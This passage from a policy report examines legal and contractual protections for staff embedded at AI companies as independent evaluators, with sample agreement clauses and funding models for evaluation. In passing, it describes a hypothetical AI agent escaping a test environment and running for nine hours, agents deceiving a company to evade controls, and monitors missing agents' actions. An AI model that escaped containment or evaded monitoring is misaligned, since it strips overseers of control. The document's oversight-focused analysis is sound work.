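| US federal bill (not in force) | Current and former AI employees; unclear for evaluators' staff | Violations of law; failures to respond to substantial dangers | Federal government, including Congress | Unclear |

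None of the laws in force, or due in January, requires a company to let evaluators use its internal channel. In California, Maya therefore has no legal right to the two most useful features of SB 53's channel, which are a monthly update on the investigation and a quarterly report to the company's officers and directors. If the accusation concerns an officer or director, that person doesn't receive the report.

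### Whether any law would restore access

SB 53 has strong remedies for those it protects. A covered employee only has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues. An embedded evaluator would benefit greatly from such an order, because damages awarded two years later would come too late to save a four-month pilot. If a court accepted the literal reading of "covered employee", it might order the company to reactivate Maya's badge. It would be less likely to order the company to keep an agreement with her employer.

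Under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, retaliation includes some actions unrelated to employment, if they would dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting. Ending an evaluator's access agreement could well do so. But the Act covers only how an employer treats its own employees, so it doesn't protect an evaluator's staff unless the AI company counts as their employer. British law has the same limit, and the RAISE Act gives them no whistleblower protection.

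The EU Directive is the most promising because it lists the early termination or cancellation of a contract for goods or services as an example of retaliation, and it also protects organisations that the reporting person works for. Together, these provisions come close to describing the case of an evaluator that loses its access agreement because an employee reported the AI company.

An unpaid access agreement may not count as a contract for services, although the Directive bans any form of retaliation and its list of examples is not exhaustive. If the company instead let the agreement expire, the evaluator would have to show that it lost something it would otherwise have had, which is difficult when nobody promised a renewal.

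Companies' lawyers see some legal risk in cutting off access. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to its corporate clients, suggests that companies consider involving counsel before they cut off access to their systems or premises for someone who has raised a concern. The advice mentions employees and independent contractors. Maya is neither, so the company may think that cutting her off carries less risk.

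### Reports made as part of the job

Lawyers use the term "duty speech" for reports an employee makes as part of her normal work. Some whistleblower laws protect it weakly, because an employer can argue that she was only doing her job, not blowing the whistle. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from AIWI, warns that American states treat duty speech inconsistently, and it lists evaluators, safety researchers and red-teamers among those at risk.

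This is a serious problem for an evaluator, since finding and reporting faults is her whole job. Suppose Maya's draft report mentions a disabled monitor and the company complains to her managers. If her managers take her off the project, they could say they were dissatisfied with a piece of her work and that she never made a protected report.

California's section 1102.5 applies whether or not disclosing the information is part of the employee's job, and New York's section 740 has similar wording. SB 53's whistleblower section and the matching section in Illinois lack this wording, but both protect only people whose job is to assess or manage risk. If a court excluded reports made in the course of that job, these sections would protect very little, so the argument that Maya was only doing her job ought to fail.

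Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act may not protect an evaluator's staff who report an AI company's failures. The Act excludes matters that the worker or her employer has the function of detecting, investigating or prosecuting, unless the employer itself was at fault. This exclusion seems meant for bodies such as the police and inspectorates, but an AI company could argue that an evaluation organisation's function is to detect the company's failures.

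### What a secrecy agreement cannot forbid

Maya or her employer has probably signed a confidentiality agreement that binds her. SB 53 and SB 315 stop developers from making contracts that prevent protected reports, but only for covered employees. Two federal rules apply more widely.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives any individual immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The individual doesn't have to be the company's employee, so Maya could show the June records to the Attorney General's staff.

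The immunity doesn't cover giving the records to a journalist or publishing them in a report. It requires a suspected violation of law, so it may not help someone who has found a danger that no law forbids. It protects individuals, so an evaluator's organisation may not qualify if it sends the records in its own name. The immunity also may not prevent the company from suing for breach of contract, and it doesn't oblige the company to keep giving the evaluator access.

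The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede an individual from contacting the regulator about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule could protect an evaluator who finds that a company has misled its investors about safety, but not one whose concern is unrelated to investors. Debevoise reports that the SEC now puts less emphasis on enforcing the rule. The firm still advises companies to check their employee and contractor agreements against it, because a later administration could enforce it more strictly.

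A person who meets the EU Directive's conditions can lawfully disclose a trade secret if she reasonably believes this is necessary to reveal a breach, and her contract cannot waive that right. British law similarly voids agreements that would prevent a protected disclosure. Neither law gives an evaluator a general right to publish what she has seen.

### Maya in San Francisco and Aoife in Dublin

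Maya first has to identify a violation of law, and an agent's escape from a test environment may not be one. The developer's public account of the incident is more likely to be one. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Saying the agent ran for 20 minutes when it ran for over nine hours could break that rule, if the incident was closely enough related to catastrophic risk. To be protected from her own employer, Maya only needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, not proof.

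She can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which accepts calls from "persons" with information about possible violations. Officials must keep her identity confidential during their initial review. She could also file a public report of a critical safety incident with California's Office of Emergency Services, but the escape probably doesn't qualify. If it hurt nobody, it would qualify only if the agent deceived the company to evade its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company might argue that any deception happened during a test designed to provoke it, which the definition excludes.

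Maya's non-profit probably can't lawfully punish her for calling the hotline, and trade-secret law probably can't be used against her for what she tells the officials. But the company can probably end the non-profit's access, and neither she nor the non-profit has a clear claim against the company. The main uncertainty is whether SB 53 covers her as an employee.

Suppose her colleague Aoife finds the same records while embedded in the company's Dublin office. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, amended in 2022 to implement the Directive, covers people who learn of wrongdoing through their work. It covers more kinds of wrongdoing than the Directive requires, including dangers to health and safety and breaches of most legal obligations. If the company then cancels the access agreement, Irish law appears to offer a remedy that California's doesn't. A person harmed because she or somebody else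 made a protected disclosure can sue whoever caused the harm. On its face, this lets both Aoife and her organisation sue the company.

Her case is still far from certain. The company could rely on the Irish exclusion for matters that it is her employer's job to detect. The Directive has no such exclusion, so an Irish court might refuse to apply the exclusion to breaches of EU law, but Aoife would be taking a risk by relying on that. She would also need a breach to report. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it defines those mainly by the harm they cause, and an agent that ran for nine hours without harming anyone may not count. Finally, the access agreement is probably with an American parent company and may be subject to California law, so the parties could spend months arguing about which court should hear the case.

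Aoife is still better protected than Maya. An evaluation organisation that places people in both cities should take legal advice in each before a problem arises, because the legal protections differ even when the evidence is the same.

### What AIWI recommends, and the objections

Ganz and Koch want whistleblower laws to cover third parties that assess or manage critical risks, and those parties' employees. The laws would explicitly protect duty speech, and whistleblower rights would override confidentiality agreements. Ganz and Koch also suggest protecting "persons" instead of "individuals", which would let an organisation claim protection in its own name. They would treat any adverse employment action within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise, and set fines as a share of revenue.

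These proposals would close most, but not all, of the gap. The guide defines retaliation as disadvantage at the workplace, and its examples are things an employer does, such as dismissing staff, reducing their hours or withholding promotions. A law that copied this list could protect evaluation organisations in principle and still leave companies free to end their access. The law should list ending an access agreement as a form of retaliation, as the EU Directive does for service contracts.

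Ganz and Koch do not recommend seeking protection for going public in America, because they consider such protection unprecedented there. That is an overstatement, since federal civil servants can be protected when they speak to the press, and the new sentence in Illinois law does not specify who must receive a disclosure. Their advice may still be politically sound, since the California legislature dropped contractors from a much milder bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed that bill, and other business groups would support it only with amendments.

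The most serious objection to covering evaluators is that companies might give them less access. Access is voluntary, and a company that risks a lawsuit whenever it ends an arrangement may decide not to begin one. If the 90-day presumption applied to access agreements, any report that Transluce's staff made during their six-week pilot at OpenAI would make the pilot's scheduled end look like retaliation. An evaluator could exploit this by reporting something minor just before its agreement expired. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by exempting end dates agreed in advance, but companies could then offer shorter agreements.

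Companies can also object that wider protection would increase the risk of leaks, because evaluators see the secrets of several competitors. That is a good reason not to protect public disclosures, but it applies only weakly to confidential reports to the authorities. California and Illinois already exempt covered employees' reports from their public records laws, and could do the same for evaluators' reports.

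The ban on gagging evaluators that California dropped in 2025 would be a sensible place to start. A company would lose little under it and could still end an evaluator's access whenever their agreement allowed. A legal remedy for lost access would do more for evaluators' independence, but it would also give companies more reason to refuse access, at least while the law lets them.

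## Writing an agreement that protects the evaluator

An access agreement can protect an evaluator where the law does not, if the evaluator negotiates the protection before a dispute begins. Three documents from September 2026 suggest what to ask for.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, and more than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter sets five conditions for companies. They should use independent evaluators who keep full editorial control, and embed several organisations with different expertise. They should also let evaluators be open about their methods, findings and terms, protect them from retaliation, and give them as much access as highly privileged employees have.

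Three days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sorted the terms of an agreement into four areas: access rights, security and the handling of information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protections. On 30 September, Apollo Research published principles for the narrower task of evaluating whether a scheming model might escape its developer's control.

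The three documents are less independent than they look. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper both co-wrote the paper and signed the letter. Staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce also signed the letter, and the paper thanks Apollo's chief executive and its head of research for comments. The documents' agreement therefore reflects what a fairly small community wants, and some of its members would benefit from the terms. The table compares the letter and the paper, which both deal with embedded evaluation in general.

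| Clause | Open letter | Embedded-assessment paper |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access equal to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | The same, plus a way to request more and a reason for each refusal |
| Length | Nothing | Continuous, with shorter reviews as a stopgap |
| Ending access | Nothing | Terms for revoking access; no list of permitted grounds |
| Notice and publicity | Evaluators can disclose their terms; nothing on an early end | If a company blocks the findings, the purpose and dates still become public |
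| Editorial control | With the evaluator; time-limited redactions for five kinds of interest | With the evaluator; narrow redactions; reports at least every quarter |
| Funding | Funding that continues after an unflattering finding | No payment tied to findings |
| Lawsuits | "Reasonable protections against retaliatory litigation" | A contractual safe harbour |
| Board | Prompt and unfiltered contact | For serious or unresolved concerns, after a named senior employee |
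| Reports by individual staff | Nothing | To public authorities, without retaliation; nothing on the company's own hotline |

### Scope and length

A clause on scope prevents the company from narrowing the work once it has begun. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They asked for a fuller set of transcripts, and OpenAI agreed to two extra visits, so they spent six days on site instead of the planned two. An evaluator should not have to rely on such goodwill. Charnock and colleagues would have the company grant any request for relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share. The drawback for the company is that it cannot know in advance how much staff time the requests will take.

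The documents differ on how to define the scope. Apollo builds its evaluations around the developer's safety claims. The paper defines areas to cover, such as the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and proposes that later assessments range more widely and find problems nobody thought to ask about. A list of claims makes it easier to tell whether the evaluator has finished, but a company could use a strict list to rule out accidental findings, such as Maya's nine-hour discrepancy. An agreement could use claims to set the evaluator's tasks and still let the evaluator follow up a serious problem outside those tasks.

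The length of access affects how freely an evaluator can investigate. Under a fixed term, an evaluator may drop an unexpected lead because the deadline is near. A flexible term, which ends when the evaluator has completed agreed tests or reached an agreed level of confidence, avoids this but can lead to arguments about when the work is done. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous access because a company's internal systems change too fast for an occasional review to stay accurate. They recognise that working closely with a company for a long time could compromise the evaluator, and suggest that colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings from time to time.

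"Continuous" still needs a legal meaning, because an agreement without an end date may be easy to cancel. One solution is a rolling term. The agreement runs for twelve months, and every three months it extends by another three unless the company gives notice. Until then, the evaluator always has at least nine months of guaranteed access left, instead of access that steadily runs down as it would under a fixed term. The company can't end the arrangement simply by letting it lapse.

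### Grounds for ending access, and telling the public

A company needs to be able to cut off an evaluator who steals secrets, possibly within minutes, so Charnock and colleagues include rapid revocation of access among their security measures. Neither they nor the letter's signatories list the grounds on which a company may end the whole arrangement. This is the largest gap in both documents, because a company that can end the arrangement for any reason can end it over a bad finding without breaking any other clause.

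The company should be able to end the agreement on only a few grounds, all concerning the evaluator's conduct or the law. This would prevent it from leaving for ordinary business reasons, such as a change of strategy or a tight budget. The company will probably resist this clause more than any other, and a long notice period might be a reasonable compromise.

The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let the company withdraw before publication and block the findings. The public would learn only the purpose and dates of the engagement. Charnock and colleagues think the clause could persuade hesitant companies to take part, but they leave it out of their recommendations, and elsewhere they call for guarantees that companies cannot block publication. The clause would also conflict with the letter, which allows only redactions. It may be tolerable in a first pilot with a company that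 would otherwise refuse, and it is better than METR's silent exit, which also hid that a company had taken part.

A company can't quietly remove an evaluator if the end of the work must be made public. Apollo Research uses the term "meta-transparency" for its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. A good clause would extend that right to the end of the work and require the evaluator to announce it, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may stay silent if speaking is optional. The company gives up some control over its reputation, because even if it has an innocent reason for ending the work, some readers won't believe it.

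### Editorial control and funding

The letter and the paper both give the evaluator editorial control, which prevents a company from rewriting or suppressing a finding. The practical disagreement is about redactions. The letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Dario Amodei's proposal, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, would also allow a company to redact anything commercially sensitive or legally privileged. The letter's wording is safer because "commercially sensitive" could describe nearly any embarrassing fact about a product.

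An agreement should also specify what the company may never redact. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. A company that already accepts that it can't remove findings for being unfavourable would give up little by agreeing not to redact the main conclusions either.

Charnock and colleagues want a detailed report at least once a quarter. California's SB 53 sets the same default schedule for developers to send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. Charnock and colleagues also want the company to publish a response stating which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it rejects the others. This partly answers a worry in Apollo's principles that findings may carry little weight in a company's decisions, because the company would have to explain why it rejected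 a recommendation.

The letter sets a stricter standard for funding than the paper. Under the letter, evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue after an unflattering conclusion, while the paper only rules out payments that depend on findings. A payment that meets the paper's standard can still stop when the company ends the contract. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $1.2 million for a year's work in monthly instalments, and receives a harsh report after four months. If the company can end the contract at once, the evaluator loses $800,000. If it has to keep paying for six months after giving notice, the evaluator loses $200,000, but the company pays for work it may no longer want.

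For an evaluator that takes no fee, the company could instead commit all the computing power at the start, including enough to finish the report. Clauses like this would not make Accenture acceptable under the letter, which says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company.

### Lawsuits and the safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise that good-faith evaluation will not lead to legal action or the loss of an account. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers who look for flaws may technically break the law or a company's terms. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recommended in 2020 that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and commit not to sue over it.

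Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed the same for AI in 2024. Someone who tests a chatbot's safeguards has to ask for things that its terms of use forbid, so the company could suspend the tester's account or sue the tester. According to Charnock and colleagues, the proposal consisted of a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against suspension.

Companies now commonly promise not to sue outsiders who report security flaws through their official programmes. These promises are designed for people who test a product from outside, and don't clearly cover someone who reads internal records and publishes a judgement on them. Public accounts of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention a similar promise for embedded evaluators, so it is unclear whether any evaluator has one.

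The technical half of the 2024 proposal, which protects access, is also missing from later texts. Charnock and colleagues define a safe harbour as a commitment not to take legal action, and the letter's protection concerns lawsuits and funding. An embedded evaluator's badge and laptop give her the access that a user account gives an outside researcher, and a company is much more likely to take them away than to sue her. An agreement that follows the 2024 proposal in full would therefore protect her access too.

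The paper's safe harbour covers testing within the agreed scope and reporting through the agreed process. The letter covers retaliation for "discovering information" and doesn't say that the information must be within scope. The letter's wording would suit Maya better, since she found the June records while working on something else. A company could reasonably require her to have come across them honestly, not by searching unrelated files.

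A good-faith clause mainly prevents an evaluator from narrowing its tests or softening its conclusions for fear of legal costs. The company gives up the right to sue over honest mistakes but keeps the right to sue over theft or deliberate leaks. Honest mistakes can still be expensive for the company, since an attack on a live monitor may set off false alarms or disrupt real work. The agreement should name a neutral arbitrator to decide what counts as good faith, because the clause gives the evaluator little protection if the company decides alone.

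A court may also demand the evaluator's records, as when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator notify the company of any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. This is a fair concession to the company, but the duty to notify should apply only to legal demands, because if it also covered voluntary reports to the authorities, the company would hear about a whistleblower before the authorities did.

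### The board and individual staff

An evaluator's right to speak to the board prevents managers from suppressing a finding about their own work. The letter calls for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and other oversight bodies. Under the paper's proposal, evaluators first go to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who must oversee the company's response. They take serious or unresolved concerns to the board.

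The paper's order is more practical for ordinary faults, because the people who run a system can fix them fastest. METR's pilot at Anthropic apparently had no formal procedure, yet Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some agents unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the order works badly if the senior employee is part of the problem or has reasons to play it down. They also don't say which concerns are serious enough for the board. An agreement can avoid arguments about this by letting the evaluator decide, though managers then lose the chance to deal with every complaint before the directors hear of it.

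All of this concerns the evaluator as an organisation. If Maya's managers drop the matter, her employer's rights don't help her. The letter doesn't cover reporting by individual staff. The paper proposes that individuals be able to report serious safety risks or wrongdoing to the relevant authorities without retaliation from the company or their own employer, and that agreements include exceptions to confidentiality for this purpose.

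Neither document asks a company to open its internal reporting channel to evaluators' staff. The signatories and authors may have assumed that evaluators already talk to the company and don't need a hotline. But without access to the channel, a staff member who disagrees with her managers has to choose between keeping quiet and going to the government, even though the problem may be as minor as a faulty clock on a server.

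Charnock and colleagues mention two burdens on the company: extra liability and the difficulty of deciding what people may report. Opening an existing hotline to evaluators adds little to either. The exception for reports to the authorities is a greater burden, because the company can no longer control where its secrets go.

### Two sample clauses

The following clauses are illustrations in plain words. A lawyer would need to adapt them to the place and the parties.

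*Illustration: a termination clause*

1. This agreement runs for twelve months. Every three months it extends by another three, unless the company gives written notice that it will stop the extensions.
2. The company may end the agreement sooner only if the law requires it, or if the evaluator seriously breaks the security or confidentiality rules and does not put this right within 15 days. Findings, requests for access, public criticism and reports of wrongdoing are not grounds for ending it.
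3. The company must give 60 days' notice of an early end, with its reasons. Access continues during that time.
4. If the company suspects somebody of a security breach, it may suspend that person's access at once. It must give the evaluator its reasons within two business days and admit a replacement. The suspension lapses after ten business days unless the arbitrator extends it.
5. Within five business days of any notice, suspension or substantial cut in access, the evaluator must publish the date and the company's stated reason, without naming individuals. This also applies if both sides agree to end the work.
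6. When the agreement ends, a neutral third party keeps the evaluator's notes. The evaluator may use them for 90 days to finish and publish its report, and the company provides the agreed money and computing until then.

*Illustration: a reporting clause*

1. Anyone the evaluator sends to the company may use the company's internal reporting channels on the same terms as an employee, anonymously if they wish. They may report anything they come across there, inside or outside the agreed scope.
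2. They may also go directly to the board, a lawyer or a public authority without first telling the company or their own employer. The confidentiality rules do not prevent these reports.
3. Neither the company nor the evaluator may punish anyone for a report made in good faith. Punishment includes ending or narrowing the whole team's access.
4. The company must acknowledge an internal report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Its investigation does not delay the evaluator's publications or make secret what the evaluator already knew.
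5. Each person may enforce this clause. The arbitrator may order the company to restore access while a dispute continues.

The last point matters because Maya's employer signed the agreement and she did not, so a court might not let her rely on it unless the agreement gives her that right. The arbitrator's order matters because an unpaid evaluator would struggle to put a figure on its losses, which makes money a poor remedy.

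### A company that wants a quiet exit

Suppose an evaluator shows the company a draft report concluding that the company's monitors missed a third of what its AI agents did. The managers want to remove the evaluation team without anyone noticing.

The company has no grounds to end the agreement early. It can stop extending the agreement, but the evaluator must announce this within a week and keeps its access for at least nine more months. An evaluator that reports quarterly would therefore publish about three more reports after announcing that it is leaving.

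The company might instead accuse the lead researcher of a suspicious download and suspend her. This would set back the evaluation, since she may know the most about the monitors. But her replacement can carry on, and the company has two weeks to convince the arbitrator. Suspending all six members of a team in this way would attract attention, because the evaluator would have to publish six statements.

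A company that wants to hinder an evaluator would do better to cooperate slowly than to cut access. Each request might take three weeks, and the engineers who could explain the records might always be busy. The sample clause handles this poorly, because a delay isn't obviously a "substantial cut". Negotiators should add a deadline for answering requests, perhaps five business days, and let the evaluator publish a list of requests the company refused or answered late.

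The company could also offer the evaluator a larger contract next year in exchange for leaving quietly now. The duty to announce an agreed ending is meant to prevent this, but the two parties can always agree to change that part of the contract. The best safeguard is to publish both clauses when the work begins, along with the due dates for reports. Journalists and other evaluators would then know what to ask if a quarterly report failed to appear.

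Now suppose the company learns that Maya used its hotline to report the June records, and it revokes her badge, saying that she opened files unrelated to her study. The reporting clause protects her report even if it concerns matters outside the agreed scope, but she still has to show that the report was the reason for her removal. The agreement could follow SB 53 and shift the burden of proof to the company. Even then, she could be locked out for days while the arbitrator considers an order, and the records might change in the meantime.

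Few companies will accept every term, so an evaluator that has to choose should probably hold out for the duty to announce changes in access and the right of its staff to report. A company that intends to behave well loses little by agreeing to these, and both make it harder for a company to break its other promises unnoticed. The limited grounds for termination and the rolling term are worth more, but they require the company to give up much more, so they may have to wait until a pilot has gone well. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, yet two months later Transluce accepted access at OpenAI that it openly said fell short of an employee's.

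### What a contract cannot do

A contract cannot oblige a company to renew it. It can include an option to extend, as the rolling term does, but the company has to agree to that option and can eventually stop the extensions. A clause that barred the company from stopping them because of a bad report would be hard to enforce, since the company could nearly always give another reason, such as its budget or a better evaluator. The clause might also make companies unwilling to sign.

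The sample clauses share a weakness that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. An evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to judge the company leniently.

A contract also cannot bind a company that doesn't sign it. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies that agree to voluntary assessments take on legal and reputational risks that companies that refuse avoid. Each protection for the evaluator slightly increases the risks of agreeing. Charnock and colleagues would eventually like evaluators to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, but they expect this to be difficult to arrange while assessments remain voluntary.

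A government can also pressure a company to break its agreement with an evaluator. Politico reported that the White House asked companies to hold models back from the UK's AI Security Institute. If it did, a clause that lets a company withdraw access only when "the law requires it" would not excuse a company for obeying an informal request. The company might still comply and accept the breach, because it has more to fear from its own government than from an arbitrator. The evaluator could at least publish the reason the company gave.

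## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator has an incentive to please a company that may invite it back, and no contract can remove that incentive. A law or a shared fund could remove it by having someone else choose and pay the evaluator. The best evidence that this works comes from pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own private auditor, and could switch to another the next year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test different rules. The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, moved to the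 new rules, and the rest stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the readings soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting more honest people.

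The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off.

The experiment changed the assignment, the pay and the checking at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

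### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators may lose access if they report the truth, much as auditors in Gujarat risked losing clients. If a third party assigned and paid the evaluators, they would probably become more candid, as the auditors did.

The checking is harder to copy. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team could likewise repeat a random sample of some AI findings, such as scores on capture-the-flag tasks or the share of a company's agents that its monitors cover. But nobody can check METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before in this way, because there is no agreed way to measure the speed of improvement. Paying for accuracy would not help much there either, because an AI evaluator with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe a mild conclusion, whereas many of the Gujarat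 auditors probably knew that their numbers were false.

Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Suppose four organisations can assess how a company controls its AI agents. One has a business partnership with the company and another has just hired two of the company's staff, so only two remain in the draw. The company can easily get to know both, and each can expect to assess it again soon.

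The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that could act on the auditors' reports. Most American arrangements for AI have no such regulator. A more honest report would still inform the public, but the company could ignore it.

### A pool that assigns evaluators

The most detailed plan for assigning AI evaluators is in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Several American bills also use the term.

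Under their plan, a law would make AI companies pay sliding-scale fees into a common fund. One body would decide which IVOs are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would invite the qualified IVOs to bid for each job by submitting a plan of what they would test and what access they would need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would compare the bids on competence first and price second, and could rotate the work among equally good candidates. The company could object to the chosen IVO only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

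The administrator would pay the IVO in stages, for instance when it finished collecting data and when it delivered its report. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward favorable ones. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. This reserve is the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's backchecks.

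Recruiting enough evaluators would probably be harder than funding them. Suppose six companies each had two teams of six evaluators, and each evaluator cost $500,000 a year including overheads. The fund would need $36 million a year, or $6 million per company. Anthropic alone expects to spend at least $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture. But the fund would also need 72 evaluators, about twice METR's entire staff.

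A bigger danger is that somebody else's influence over the evaluator replaces the company's. In the earlier example, a harsh report raised the evaluator's risk of losing four rounds of access from 5% to 30%, an added expected loss of 1 unit. If a fund chose evaluators without regard to their findings, the added loss would be zero. If the fund's managers were friendly with the industry and a harsh report raised the risk to 15%, the added loss would be (0.15 − 0.05) × 4 × 1 = 0.4 units. Managers who wanted alarming reports could distort the findings in the other direction. Kalkar and colleagues would bar both companies and IVOs from governing the fund, which helps, but the managers would still need to understand AI, and most people who do have worked with one or the other.

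The precedents are weaker than they appear. Kalkar and colleagues draw heavily on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. It is a good precedent for a compulsory fee, because the law requires listed companies to contribute to its budget. But the fee pays for the board's inspections, and the companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

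Before the 2008 financial crisis, as Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that failed to get a top rating for a bundle of mortgages could go to another rating agency. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign the agencies. The final law instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the board was never created. A similar proposal for AI would face companies with at least as much influence as those in finance.

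### Money from a trust, the state or an insurer

Companies could set up a pool without waiting for a law. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the board members' contracts. Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a decision, but it can decline to add more when the money runs out. A trust like this would protect AI evaluators' income for several years, but not their access, which each company would still control.

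Governments could also pay evaluators. An article in Tech Policy Press warned that many evaluators are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The European think tank interface has called for the EU and its member states to build up the market with grants and competitions. Public money would remove the financial dependence on the company, but a government can cut an evaluator's budget after an inconvenient report, and public salaries rarely compete with those of AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues mention the Health Effects Institute, an American body that researches air pollution, as a possible compromise. The Environmental Protection Agency and the vehicle industry fund it jointly, and separate committees oversee and review the research so that neither funder controls the results.

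AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to hire a strict evaluator. This seems promising for ordinary harms such as faulty medical advice. It is less suited to catastrophes, because the policy limit caps the insurer's losses. If the policy pays up to $1 billion, the insurer has little financial reason to care whether an accident costs $2 billion or $200 billion.

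Audits could also spread without a law. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, who now runs an institute that promotes AI audits, told Fortune (2026) that insurers, investors or large business customers might start to demand them. The institute's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from such demand.

### Accreditation, other business and rotation

Accreditation would let a trusted body decide who may act as an auditor, by testing evaluators' skills and withdrawing approval from those who did poor work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described existing work on checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" similar to the PCAOB, with government-approved standards. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to run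 an accreditation scheme.

Accreditation is difficult because there are few standards to accredit against yet. An examiner can check whether a person follows a test procedure correctly, but that is little use if nobody has shown that the test measures what it should. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want accreditation to begin with things examiners can already check, such as technical expertise and controls on conflicts of interest, and to cover only particular kinds of work. Demanding requirements would also favour large firms like Accenture over small non-profits, which may find it harder to pay for the paperwork.

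An accreditor can be captured too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in a case that included its use of secret PCAOB information about which of its audits the board would inspect. Former PCAOB employees brought some of this information when they joined KPMG, and a serving employee leaked more. An accreditor can also lose political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the plan failed in the Senate.

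Limiting what else evaluators can sell to the companies they assess would address a conflict of interest that would remain even if companies no longer chose their evaluators. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* cites the classic case, Arthur Andersen, in arguing for stronger AI laws. Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting, and in 2000 it earned more from the consulting than from the audit. Kalkar and colleagues would stop IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. This rule would suit METR but be hard on Apollo Research, because the few companies Apollo might evaluate are among the most likely buyers of its monitoring tools.

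Rotation limits the time an evaluator has to grow close to a company. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and EU law normally requires listed companies to change their audit firm after ten. Some evidence from banking suggests that a change of examiner matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn on a fixed timetable. Federal examiners downgraded a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did.

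But a new team needs time to learn how a company works, and embedded evaluators have had little time to do so. Five years is also a very long time in AI. There are too few evaluators to replace whole organisations often, so a better rule for now might be to rotate individuals every year or two and have a second organisation repeat part of the work.

### Inspectors with a legal right to be there

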